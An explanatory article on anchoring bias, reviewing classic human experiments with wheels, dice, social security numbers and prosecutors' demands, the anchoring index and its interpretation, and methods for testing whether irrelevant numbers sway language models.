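# Using classic anchoring experiments to test whether irrelevant numbers sway language models

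## What an anchoring experiment measures

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to move towards a number they have just considered, called the anchor. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in 1974, using numbers from a wheel of fortune. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe later findings of anchoring in price estimates, probability judgements, negotiations and court sentences. An irrelevant anchor carries no information about the quantity being estimated, and its source makes this plain. A sensible judge would give some weight to an informative anchor, such as a figure from a reliable source.

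Researchers now run the same experiments on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people give these models work that is full of numbers. A model that estimates the cost of a repair may find last year's invoice, the customer's own guess and a ticket number in the same email thread. The estimate should depend on the invoice but not on the ticket number. If the ticket number moves the estimate, a reader can't tell from the answer, and anyone who can add a figure to the thread can push the result up or down. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, points out that models increasingly make decisions in sequence and process text written to persuade them. A skewed figure at one step then becomes the input to the next.

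Standard benchmarks, the sets of tasks that developers use to score models, would probably miss a fault like this because few of their questions include an irrelevant number. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) defends tests of cognitive bias on the ground that they can expose regular tendencies in a model's answers, even though they don't prove that the model thinks like a person.

### Two questions and three groups

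*Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) explains that the word "anchoring" has had three meanings: a procedure, the result it produces, and the mental process behind that result. An experiment shows only the procedure and the result, and psychologists still argue over theories of the process.

The usual procedure starts with a quantity that most people know only roughly. The researcher randomly assigns each participant a high or low anchor, then asks whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor (the comparative question) and what the true value is (the absolute question). The journal article *What have I just done?* gives an example from earlier work. Some people first say whether the Mississippi River is longer or shorter than 70 miles, and others say whether it is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles. The second group then estimates a greater length.

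Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the anchor, so a difference between their estimates that is too large to be due to chance must come from the anchor. The comparative question makes sure that people attend to the number. Chapman and Johnson note that anchoring can occur without this question, but only when something else makes people attend enough to the number.

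A third group, the calibration group, answers the absolute question without seeing an anchor. Researchers use its answers as a baseline and to choose the anchors. Mussweiler and colleagues typically set the anchors one standard deviation above and below the group's mean.

The same authors describe a compact classroom version that needs only about 20 people. Everyone answers four pairs of questions, two with high anchors and two with low ones, and a second version of the questionnaire swaps the high and low anchors. Because the quantities have different units, the researcher works out how many standard deviations each estimate lies from the average answer to that question before pooling the results. The instructions tell participants that a randomising device picked the anchors, which matters a good deal for interpreting the result.

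### The anchoring index

A gap of hundreds of miles between two groups' estimates is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart their anchors were. Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman addressed this problem in their 1995 paper, *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt their experiment so that language models could take part. It reports that the original involved 156 Berkeley students and 15 uncertain quantities, with 53 students in the calibration group and 103 who saw anchors.

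Jacowitz and Kahneman took their anchors from the 15th and 85th percentiles of the calibration group's answers, so about 15% of that group had guessed below the low anchor and about 15% above the high one. This makes the anchors for a mountain's height and a city's population comparably extreme relative to what people believe. It also lets researchers test for anchoring with the comparative question alone. If the low anchor had no effect, roughly 15% of the people who saw it should say that the true value lies below it. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) reports that the actual share was much larger, so the anchor had already shifted people's judgement before they gave an estimate.

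The anchoring index then compares the movement of the estimates with the distance between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the anchors did, as they would if everyone repeated the number they were given. For the Mississippi, the median estimates in the 1995 study were 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one. That is a difference of 1,200 miles between estimates, and the anchors were 1,930 miles apart, so the index is 1,200 ÷ 1,930, or about 0.62. The typical value across the study's questions was about 0.49, which Bose uses as the human baseline for models.

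The calibration group's median lets researchers measure the effect of each anchor separately. Suppose they ask how many kilometres of cycle path a city has. The calibration group's median answer is 200, with a 15th percentile of 80 and an 85th percentile of 480, so the anchors are 80 and 480. People who see the low anchor give a median of 170, and people who see the high anchor give 340. The anchoring index is (340 − 170) ÷ (480 − 80), or 0.425. The low anchor lowered the median by 30, a quarter of the 120 between the calibration median and that anchor, while the high anchor raised it by 140, half of the corresponding 280. Most of the effect came from the high anchor, which researchers couldn't tell from the index alone.

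An average over many questions can also hide how a model responds to individual anchors. A model that ignored the anchor on half of the questions and repeated it exactly on the other half would have a mean index of 0.5, very near the human value, but would never give the partly shifted answers that people give. The index therefore needs to be examined question by question. Its calculation also varies between studies. For example, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) computes it on logarithms of the estimates and anchors.

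### What a shifted answer can mean

The index measures how far the answers moved. Whether that movement counts as bias is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity for language models as the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon behind it. They reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

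An anchoring test can give consistent results without measuring anchoring. A test is reliable if it gives the same result each time, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) repeats the textbook rule that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. For example, an anchoring test could return an index of zero on every run because the model has memorised the answers to all the questions. The test would then be reliably measuring the model's general knowledge. For this sort of problem, Bean and colleagues suggest testing the knowledge separately first.

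When the answers do move, there are three ways to read the shift.

Anchoring may be a bias, meaning that a person's estimate follows a number even though they know it has no bearing on the quantity. Chapman and Johnson concentrate on uninformative anchors because it is hard to describe a number's influence as a rational use of evidence when the people it influences call it irrelevant themselves.

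The shift may also be a reasonable use of information. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents value a house, giving some a listing price of $65,900 and others one of $83,900. Agents given the higher price valued the house more highly. Mussweiler and colleagues describe the listing price as clearly informative, while Chapman and Johnson, citing the same study in their 1999 paper, say it should have been irrelevant to the appraisal. The first view seems closer to the truth, since a listing price usually reflects the opinion of somebody who knows the house and the market. If so, some movement towards the listing price is correct, and an experiment with one high and one low price cannot show how much movement is too much.

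It may be reasonable to use an anchor even when the information it provides is poor. Bose raises the case of a question about something invented for the test. The anchor is then the only number available, so staying close to it is arguably the best anyone could do.

Alternatively, the wording of the test may have produced the shift. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect speakers to say relevant things, so someone who hears "Is the river longer or shorter than 2,000 miles?" may reasonably infer that the answer is near 2,000. Chapman and Johnson regard this as a sort of demand effect, a response to what the experimenter seems to want. It borders on reasonable use of information. But the hint comes from the act of asking, and it should disappear if the same number appears where it implies nothing about the answer, which is why the classroom instructions stress the randomising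 device.

Wording is a wider problem with language models. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that models are overly sensitive to how a prompt is phrased, and *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that rewording moral scenarios made models' answers diverge from people's at least some of the time. If an anchoring effect appears under one phrasing and vanishes under an equally fair one, the experiment has mostly measured the effect of the phrasing.

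A study of experienced trial judges shows how hard it can be to tell bias from reasonable use of information. Judges who considered a prosecutor's demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months in the same case, an anchoring index of a little over a third. A prosecutor's demand normally carries some information about the seriousness of a crime, which favours the view that the judges used it reasonably. But the prosecutor in this study was explicitly described as a computer science student with no legal expertise, and Mussweiler and colleagues, two of whom have published on the experiment, present the result as a bias. That interpretation looks stronger here, though a judge used to listening to prosecutors might dispute it.

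### Putting the questions to a language model

The experimenter's side of the conversation becomes a prompt, the text the model receives. The model continues this text one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. The same prompt can lead to "1,200 miles" on one run and "2,300 miles" on the next, so researchers repeat each question many times to see how much the answers vary.

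A setting called temperature controls how much the runs vary. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if three possible answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Close to 0, the model gives the most likely answer nearly every time, so twenty runs provide little more information than one. Bose set the temperature at 0.7 so that repeated runs would differ, and acknowledges that he chose the value ad hoc and tried no other.

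Each run should also start a fresh conversation, because a model reads everything earlier in the same conversation, including anchors from previous questions. In Jhang's recent experiment, every question went to the model in a separate call with no memory of the others, in shuffled order. Each of the 50 questions had a version without an anchor, versions with a high or low number from an unrelated random-number generator, and versions with the same numbers from a "reliable reference source".

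Researchers can ask the same model the same question with a high anchor, a low anchor and no anchor, starting a fresh conversation each time so that earlier answers don't carry over. Human experiments need separate groups for this, because someone who has estimated the length of a river once cannot answer again as if they had never thought about it.

Researchers can sometimes read a model's probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions, each with nine numerical options that include the true value and both anchors. The prompt opens with an irrelevant sentence that mentions a slot machine and contains the anchor. The paper weights each option by its probability to calculate the expected value of the answer, then compares it with the expected value under a matched control prompt. *Anchors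 in the Machine* (2025) likewise tests whether the expected value rises under the high anchor.

This method detects shifts that sampled answers can hide. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the options 100, 200 and 300, giving an expected value of 200. If a high anchor changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the expected value rises to 230. The most likely answer is still 200, so sampling at a very low temperature would show no change.

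Direct readings are easiest with open-weight models, which researchers can download and run on their own machines. Researchers can see less of how commercial services run. Jhang notes that for several of the models he tested, he could not fully observe the system prompts (instructions the provider places ahead of the user's text), sampling controls and random seeds. A difference between two commercial models could therefore come from settings the researcher never saw.

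A large number of runs can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. A thousand answers from one model to one question show very precisely how that model behaves on that question, but they are not equivalent to answers from a thousand people. Bose, who released 41,904 trials, warns against treating them as independent samples. Adding more questions and phrasings would strengthen an anchoring result more than running the same prompt more times.

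## Human experiments with random numbers

A test with an irrelevant anchor works only if participants accept that the number is uninformative. Psychologists have tried to ensure this by taking numbers from a wheel, slips of paper, social security numbers and dice. In the best-known experiments, the number still influenced people's answers. Some later experiments used numbers that nobody could mistake for a hint and found almost no effect.

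### A wheel that stopped at 10 or 65

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, participants watched the spin of a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, which the researchers had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* gives the median estimates as 25% for people who saw a 10 and 45% for people who saw a 65. The anchoring index is the difference between the median estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, which here is 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36.

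Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups knew different amounts about the United Nations. People who had just watched the wheel spin also had no reason to trust its number as they might trust one chosen by an expert. Carelessness is a poor explanation too, since paying people for accuracy did not get rid of the effect.

The original report is a very short passage in a review article about several biases. It omits the number of participants, the spread of their answers and the results for the other percentages they estimated. It also gives no figures from a calibration group, so we can't tell whether the 10 lowered estimates, the 65 raised them, or both. Tversky and Kahneman don't report whether any participants doubted that the wheel was random.

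According to the report, the instructions told participants to reach their estimate by moving up or down from the number on the wheel. Participants who did this were using the number because the experimenter had asked them to, which is not quite the same as failing to ignore it.

### Numbers that people only copied or noticed

In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) ran five studies at the University of Virginia to test whether an uninformative number shifts people's judgement of a quantity even when nobody asks them to compare the two. They call this effect "basic anchoring".

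In the first study, 116 students took part in a sort of quiz show. Those in the anchored groups drew a slip from a bag that supposedly held a large range of numbers, but every slip read 1,930. Some said whether 1,930 was more or less than the number of countries in the United Nations, and others compared it with the number of doctors in the local phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of countries, which was 159 at the time.

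Among students who knew little about the subject, those who made either comparison gave higher estimates than those whose slip had no number. Wilson and colleagues express effect sizes as correlations, where 0.1 is small, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 large. The effect was 0.37 after the comparison with countries and 0.25 after the one with doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimates of students who rated themselves as knowledgeable did not move towards the number.

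Knowledge may protect people from anchoring only when it gives them the answer. Between 1985 and 1987, Plous surveyed more than 2,000 people about the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, after first asking whether it was greater or less than a low number (1%) or a high one (90% or 99%). The anchors strongly influenced their estimates, and people familiar with nuclear issues seemed no less susceptible. They could hardly recall the probability of a nuclear war the way a well-informed student can recall the membership of the United Nations.

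The first Virginia study did not rule out the possibility that students who had considered 1,930 as a possible answer to one question then considered it for the next. In the second study, 549 students copied an identification number from a sticky note. The experimenters said they had chosen it at random, but it was always between 1928 and 1935. Each student then checked something about the number, supposedly to find out which questions to answer later, and estimated how many doctors the phone book listed.

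The checks required different amounts of attention to the number. The effect was 0.48 for students who compared it with the number of doctors, 0.29 for those who only checked whether it was greater than 1920 or 1940, and 0.16 for those who noted the colour of the ink. Students who counted its four digits did not differ reliably from the group without a number. Wilson and colleagues conclude that a number sways a judgement only if it receives enough attention. The overall trend supports them, but the ink result fits less well, since noting a colour surely takes no more attention than counting digits.

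About 79% of participants who had seen a number said it had no effect on their answer, yet their average estimate was 322 doctors, compared with 221 among those who had not seen one.

The third study separated the number from the question most fully. The experimenters handed out two questionnaires together but presented them as unrelated projects. In the first, a "handwriting" survey, students copied five pages of numbers around 4,500, one page of numbers and four of words, or only words. The second, supposedly from the medical school, asked how many current students would develop cancer within 40 years. Students who had copied five pages of numbers gave higher estimates than the rest, but copying a single page of numbers made no difference.

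This result matters a great deal for the argument about relevance, but it is not very strong. The study had 110 students in five groups, and the effect was 0.19, which only just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The effect was also fragile. It disappeared by the next question, and the numbers did not affect the answers to any of four further health questions. Wilson and colleagues suggest two explanations, either of which may be right. The students by then had two numbers in memory, the copied one and their own cancer estimate, and competition between them may have weakened the effect. The anchor may also have been badly matched to those questions.

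A fourth study, with 58 students, offered a dinner for two to whoever gave the most accurate answer. The prize did not reduce the influence of the number.

All five studies used only high anchors, so estimates may have risen for reasons other than a pull towards the number. In the first study, students who read the comparative question about the United Nations gave higher estimates even when their slip was blank, and in the fourth, the prize itself raised estimates. Comparison with a group that saw no number controls for much of this. But perhaps copying out large numbers makes people readier to write large numbers in general, and only a low anchor that lowered estimates would rule that out.

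### Prices and prison sentences

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested whether arbitrary numbers affect what people will pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students first wrote down whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay.

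Students could end up actually buying the products. A random device decided which of the two answers would count. If it was the maximum, the student would buy the product whenever a randomly drawn price fell below it. This rule makes it best to state one's true maximum, because a higher figure risks paying more than the product is worth to the buyer and a lower one risks missing a good price.

Students with above-median digits named prices between 57% and 107% higher than the others. The fifth of the class with the lowest digits would pay $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the highest would pay $56. If the digits were spread evenly, the average numbers in these two groups were about 80 apart, which gives an anchoring index of roughly 0.5 for the keyboard and, by the same calculation, about 0.14 for the chocolates. Each fifth contained only 11 students, so these figures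 are very rough.

More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people know which things they like more but have only a vague idea of what any of them is worth in dollars, so an arbitrary first number can set the level of all their valuations.

To find out whether experience reduces anchoring, they then asked people to price an annoying 30-second noise they had just heard. Some of the 132 participants first considered hearing it again for 10 cents, some for 50 cents, and the rest considered no price. Averaged over nine rounds with noises of different lengths, participants asked for about 40 cents after the low anchor and 60 cents after the high one, an anchoring index of about 0.49. The gap did not close as the rounds went on. The group without an anchor asked for 44 cents, so most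 of the effect came from the high anchor.

Ariely and colleagues recognized that participants in that experiment might have taken the price the researchers picked as a sign that the noise carried a small risk to their hearing. They therefore repeated the test with 90 students, longer noises and anchors made from the first three digits of each student's social security number. Students with lower numbers asked for $3.55 on average, and those with higher numbers asked for $5.76.

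Using social security numbers as anchors rules out the suspicion that the experimenter chose the number to convey something, and real transactions give people a reason to think. But the researchers did not assign the numbers. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis point out in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (willingness to pay and willingness to accept) that the final digits are related to where and when a person was born. They think this is unlikely to affect bidding, though they can't exclude it. A larger doubt is that "Would you buy this for $70?" has the form of an offer, and in ordinary life an offer is usually some evidence of what a thing is worth.

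The same doubt applies to the experiment with the most alarming result. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) had legal professionals decide a sentence after seeing a demand set by chance. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the procedure. In the fictitious case, a woman had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Participants read the case file and the relevant passages of the penal code, and then a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then passed sentence.

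One version used practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience, who were told that the demand was a randomly generated number. Sentences ranged from acquittal to 12 months on probation and were longer after the nine-month demand. The researchers worried that some participants had not believed this was random, so in another version participants determined the demand themselves. They threw a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total three or nine, and wrote the result on their questionnaires. Sentences ranged from one month to 12, and participants who threw a nine again gave longer sentences.

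The people who threw the dice were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, not seasoned judges. That hardly weakens the result, since the judges in the other version also followed a number they had been told was random. Because the number came from dice, trust in a prosecutor's expertise cannot explain its effect, and 79% of the lawyers said the demand was not relevant to their decision. But the rest apparently thought it was, and the number still reached all the lawyers as a prosecutor's demand, which they are trained to respond to.

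### The objection from suggested relevance

The main objection to these experiments builds on Grice's point that people in conversation expect what others say to be relevant. Participants who are asked to compare a quantity with the anchor have reason to think the anchor is relevant, so those who move their estimates towards it may be cooperating sensibly with the person asking.

Telling participants that the number is random should cancel any suggestion that it is informative, provided that they believe it. They had some reason to suspect that the experimenter had arranged the number, because the wheel was rigged, the bag contained many copies of one number, and the dice were loaded. Using social security numbers does not remove all suspicion. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which a third of participants thought that an anchor made from their own social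 security number was informative. In another experiment, 57% thought that the experimenter wanted the number to influence them.

Mussweiler and colleagues accept that hints of this kind probably add to anchoring in everyday life, but they say anchoring doesn't depend on them, because it also occurs when the number is random, absurd or unrelated to the question. Plous describes an experiment in which George Quattrone and his colleagues asked whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53, and whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees. These anchors affected estimates as much as plausible ones did. Nobody could have taken 558 degrees as a hint about the weather, though a cooperative listener might still have taken it as a sign that the answer was fairly high.

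The Virginia handwriting study addresses the objection more directly, since its participants had no reason to connect the copied numbers with cancer rates. If the effect is real, suggested relevance cannot fully explain anchoring, but the evidence from this study is the weakest.

Wilson and colleagues provide a stronger reply in their fifth study, in which 408 students estimated the number of doctors in the phone book. Those who saw no number gave an average estimate of 219. Most of the others read a warning that a number in their heads could influence later answers, and were asked not to let this happen. Some of the warnings correctly explained that large numbers push estimates up. Students who read these warnings before making the comparison still gave average estimates between 487 and 539. Another group made an estimate first, averaging 745, and then read the warning. They lowered their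 answers, but these remained well above 219.

If students had been using the number as a helpful hint, a plain statement that it would spoil their answers should have stopped most of them, so the result is hard to explain by cooperation alone. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people cannot observe the number's influence and so don't know how much to subtract, which is plausible. The result doesn't prove that the comparative question has no effect, because these students had answered it too.

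Ariely and colleagues reasoned that if people treat anchors as information, the order of the anchors should not matter. They had 44 students price three different noises after considering offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the third noise, all the students had seen the same three offers. Those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents, and those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45, even though the most recent offer was 10 cents for the first group and 90 cents for the second.

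This shows that first numbers have a lasting effect. It shows less clearly that people considered the first number uninformative. Someone could take the first offer as a clue to the going rate, set a price accordingly, and then keep later prices consistent with that one. Ariely and colleagues think later prices come about through this kind of consistency.

### Numbers that were plainly random

The best way to test the objection is to keep the comparative question and make it impossible to doubt that the number is random. The anchoring effect should then shrink if people move toward the number only because they think it might mean something, but persist if the question carries an irresistible suggestion or if considering any number pulls the answer toward it.

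Fudenberg and colleagues had students at the University of California, Los Angeles, press a key in a spreadsheet to generate a random number between 0 and 99 and copy it onto their answer sheets. For each of six products, the students said whether they would sell it for that many dollars, then gave the lowest price they would accept. As in the study with business students, the researchers carried out a few of the decisions for real.

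Among 79 students, the six correlations between the random number and the selling price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. Ariely and colleagues had found correlations between 0.32 and 0.52. In a second experiment, 78 students gave the highest price they would pay, as in Ariely's study, and the random number had no significant effect for any product. A third experiment left out the explanation of why honest answers were best, in case it had made people unusually careful, and the results hardly changed. In a fourth, 108 students put a price on simple lotteries, and the random numbers again made no significant difference.

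A cordless keyboard appeared in both teams' experiments. The averages below show what people said about it, grouped by the size of their number.

| Size of the person's number | Ariely and colleagues: highest buying price | Fudenberg and colleagues: highest buying price | Fudenberg and colleagues: lowest selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $16.09 | $30.70 | $38.85 |
| Second fifth | $26.82 | $33.45 | $50.19 |
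| Middle fifth | $29.27 | $32.33 | $51.94 |
| Fourth fifth | $34.55 | $33.37 | $38.00 |
| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $28.31 | $47.28 |

Prices rise steadily in the first column but go up and down in the other two. With 79 people, a measured correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.22. This rules out an effect as large as the original for most of the products, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Fudenberg and colleagues themselves think a small effect is real, because in both selling experiments people with the highest numbers asked for at least slightly more for every product than people with the lowest numbers.

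A larger experiment in Amsterdam made the randomness even more obvious. Each of 316 students rolled a ten-sided die twice to set a price while an experimenter watched, so a six and a four meant €6.40. The students then said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price and gave the lowest price they would accept. The half with higher rolls asked for €6.07 on average, and the half with lower rolls asked for €5.79. Their rolls would have been about €5 apart on average, so the anchoring index is roughly 0.06. Given sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.2, well below the 0.49 for the annoying noise.

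In both places, participants had to consider trading at the random price, which is effectively a comparative question. So the question alone does not produce a large shift. These results support the version of the objection in which people follow a number as long as they can imagine it means something, and mostly stop when they have seen it rolled on a die.

The difference could have other causes. The original participants were business students in a classroom, while the later ones were mostly undergraduates in a laboratory, and some of the products had changed. Results with social security numbers have also varied. Fudenberg and colleagues cite two teams that used them. One found no effect on selling prices and a moderate effect on buying prices, and the other found smaller effects than the original study. If the effect shrinks even when the source of the number stays the same, the first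 estimate was probably too high, and doubts about randomness explain only part of the gap.

These failures all concern prices, so it would also be a mistake to apply them to the wheel experiment, which asked a factual question. People have bought wine and keyboards before and may have a fair idea of what they would pay, much as the knowledgeable students in Virginia had a fair idea of how many countries belong to the United Nations. Anchoring on factual questions has held up much better in replications than anchoring on prices. However, none of the experiments with factual questions described here used a truly random number. The participants who saw the wheel stop at 65 presumably believed it was random, but there is no record of whether they did.

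### The reply about floor effects

A replication may also fail because the test could not have detected the effect. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson make this argument in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), a post on their blog Data Colada, about a replication by Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List. That team repeated the annoying-noise experiment with its anchors of 10 and 50 cents. The high anchor raised prices by about 29%, roughly half the original effect and not statistically significant, and the team called this a failure to replicate.

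In the replication, nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less. Prices that low have almost no room to fall, a problem called a floor effect. Rounding can also hide an effect. If the anchor doubled the price people would accept from 3 cents to 6, most would round both figures to 5, and the data would show no difference. The sample was also slightly smaller than the original, and the results were so noisy that they were compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one.

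Simonsohn and colleagues suggest comparing the anchor's effect with that of something else that should change the price, here the length of the noise. Both effects were smaller in the replication, but the ratio between them was similar to the original. They also examined the original paper's p-values, the probabilities of getting results at least as strong if there were no effect. Researchers who publish only their lucky results tend to report p-values just under 0.05. Most of the p-values in Ariely and colleagues' paper were below 0.01, so selective reporting is an unlikely explanation. Simonsohn says he repeats the social security experiment with his students every year and presents that year's data as a success, though he and his co-authors don't claim that the effect will appear everywhere.

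This criticism of that one replication is convincing, but it applies only partly to the experiments with plainly random numbers, which the post was not about. Some of the products in Los Angeles were cheap enough for a floor on the answers to matter, since students would pay an average of $3.92 for a class organiser and $4.73 for chocolates. But they would pay $31.50 for the keyboard, which left plenty of room for lower answers, and the random number still made no visible difference. The Amsterdam students asked for about €6 for a bottle that cost €6 or €7.50 in the shop, so their answers were also well above the floor.

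## Adjustment tasks and the rival explanations of anchoring

In the experiments with wheels, dice and social security numbers, the anchor was an outside number unrelated to the question. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, also describes an experiment in which nobody supplied an anchor. The article attributes both kinds of result to people starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. Psychologists have since proposed several other explanations, and what an anchoring test on a language model could measure depends on which explanation is right.

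### Multiplying for five seconds

High school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in reverse. The median estimate was 512 for the rising sequence and 2,250 for the falling one. The correct answer is 40,320.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that students multiplied the first few numbers from left to right and then raised the result to reach an estimate. Someone who multiplies the first four numbers gets 24 in the rising sequence and 1,680 in the falling one. If students don't raise these figures enough, both groups will answer too low, and the group with the rising sequence will give lower answers. As predicted, the median estimate was about 79 times too small for the rising sequence and 18 times too small for the falling one.

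Nobody recorded where the students stopped multiplying, so we can only guess at their anchors. If they all got through four numbers, the typical estimate was 21 times the product they had reached in the rising group but only 1.3 times in the falling group, which is odd if both groups adjusted in the same way. Perhaps the falling group didn't get as far because its multiplication was harder. People may also underestimate how fast products grow, which would explain the low answers without any anchoring, but not the difference between the groups.

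A student who has reached 1,680 has done part of the calculation and knows that the answer must be higher. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) gives this task as an example of a relevant anchor, unlike the number on the wheel. The two products are equal, so the students still made a mistake, but their mistake was to make too little use of good evidence. A language model that writes out its working before it answers also produces starting values of this kind.

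Tversky and Kahneman extended the idea to other informative starting points. In an experiment by Bar-Hillel, people could bet on a single draw with a 50% chance of winning or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that is 90% red. Most preferred the seven draws, though the chance of winning was 48%. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people start from 90% and don't adjust down far enough. They explain overconfidence similarly. When people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside it about 30% of the time, perhaps because they start from their best guess and stay too close to it.

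### Values that people know are wrong

Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich looked for adjustment in questions where people have an obvious place to start. In a book chapter, they ask when George Washington was elected president and at what temperature vodka freezes. Few people know either answer, but most Americans know that the country declared independence in 1776 and elected Washington later, and most people know that vodka freezes at a lower temperature than water. The year 1776 and the freezing point of water are self-generated anchors, starting values that people think of themselves, know to be wrong, and correct. People also know whether to adjust these values up or down, which they may not know for a number on a wheel.

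*Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001) reports that when people described how they reached their answers, they mentioned adjustment only for self-generated anchors. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) proposes that people adjust too little because they stop at the first value that seems plausible unless they are able and willing to look for a better one.

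Suppose someone thinks vodka could freeze anywhere between −40 and −10 °C. She starts at 0 and goes down five degrees at a time, rejects −5 and stops at −10. If she had started at −60 and gone up, she would have stopped at −40. Either way, she stops at the edge of her plausible range closest to where she started, well short of the middle.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this process into a formula. If each step changes the estimate by s and takes p seconds, and the person takes n steps in all, the adjustment after t seconds is:

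adjustment(t) = s × (t ÷ p, rounded down) while t is less than n × p, and s × n from then on

If the person in the example adjusts in five-degree steps that take two seconds each, she has moved five degrees after three seconds and ten after four, and then she stops. If something interrupts her before that, her answer will be closer to the anchor. Time pressure should therefore increase anchoring, and so should anything else that ends the adjustment early, such as having to remember something at the same time.

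For some years, psychologists used this account only for self-generated anchors and explained anchors provided by an experimenter differently. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) argued in *The effect of accuracy motivation on anchoring and adjustment* that the division was not fundamental. They concluded that people also adjust from provided anchors, but that this is hard to detect when people are unsure which way to adjust. If they don't know whether a river is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles, trying harder may lead some to raise their estimates and others to lower them, so the average hardly changes. According to Lieder and colleagues, the 2010 paper's experiments showed that wanting to be accurate increased adjustment from both kinds of anchor, but only when people knew which way to adjust.

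### Tests of step-by-step adjustment

Much of the evidence for adjustment came from conditions that seemed to increase or reduce it, and later studies did not confirm several of those results. In a study of 48 people, Epley and Gilovich (2005) reported that a warning about anchoring made people adjust further from self-generated anchors. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the study three times with 599 people in total. The warning slightly increased adjustment in one study, made no difference in another and reduced it in the third.

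In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) ran three more replications with 657 people. They tested whether the strength of anchoring depends on warnings, mental load or "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Anchoring was robust, and none of these factors changed its strength, whether the anchors were self-generated or provided.

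The 2025 paper tested the prediction about time in four studies, with methods and analyses that the researchers had registered beforehand.

| Task | People | Time allowed | Did answers move towards the anchor? | Did less time increase anchoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type the lengths of rivers | 180 | 2 minutes for 30 rivers, or no limit | Yes | No |
| Mark distances between cities on a line | 290 | 4 to 22 seconds each | No, they moved away | No |
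| Choose between two counts of a letter | 60 | 1 second, or no limit | No | No |
| Type answers to three questions from the 1995 study by Jacowitz and Kahneman | 368 | 7 seconds each, or no limit | Yes | No |

The first and last studies are the most useful because they found an anchoring effect that time pressure could have strengthened. In the river study, the gap between answers after high and low anchors was 1,629 km with the time limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People under the limit finished in less than half the time. In the last study, people under time pressure answered in 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 seconds for the others, and the anchors influenced both groups about equally. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a margin of error of about ±0.07.

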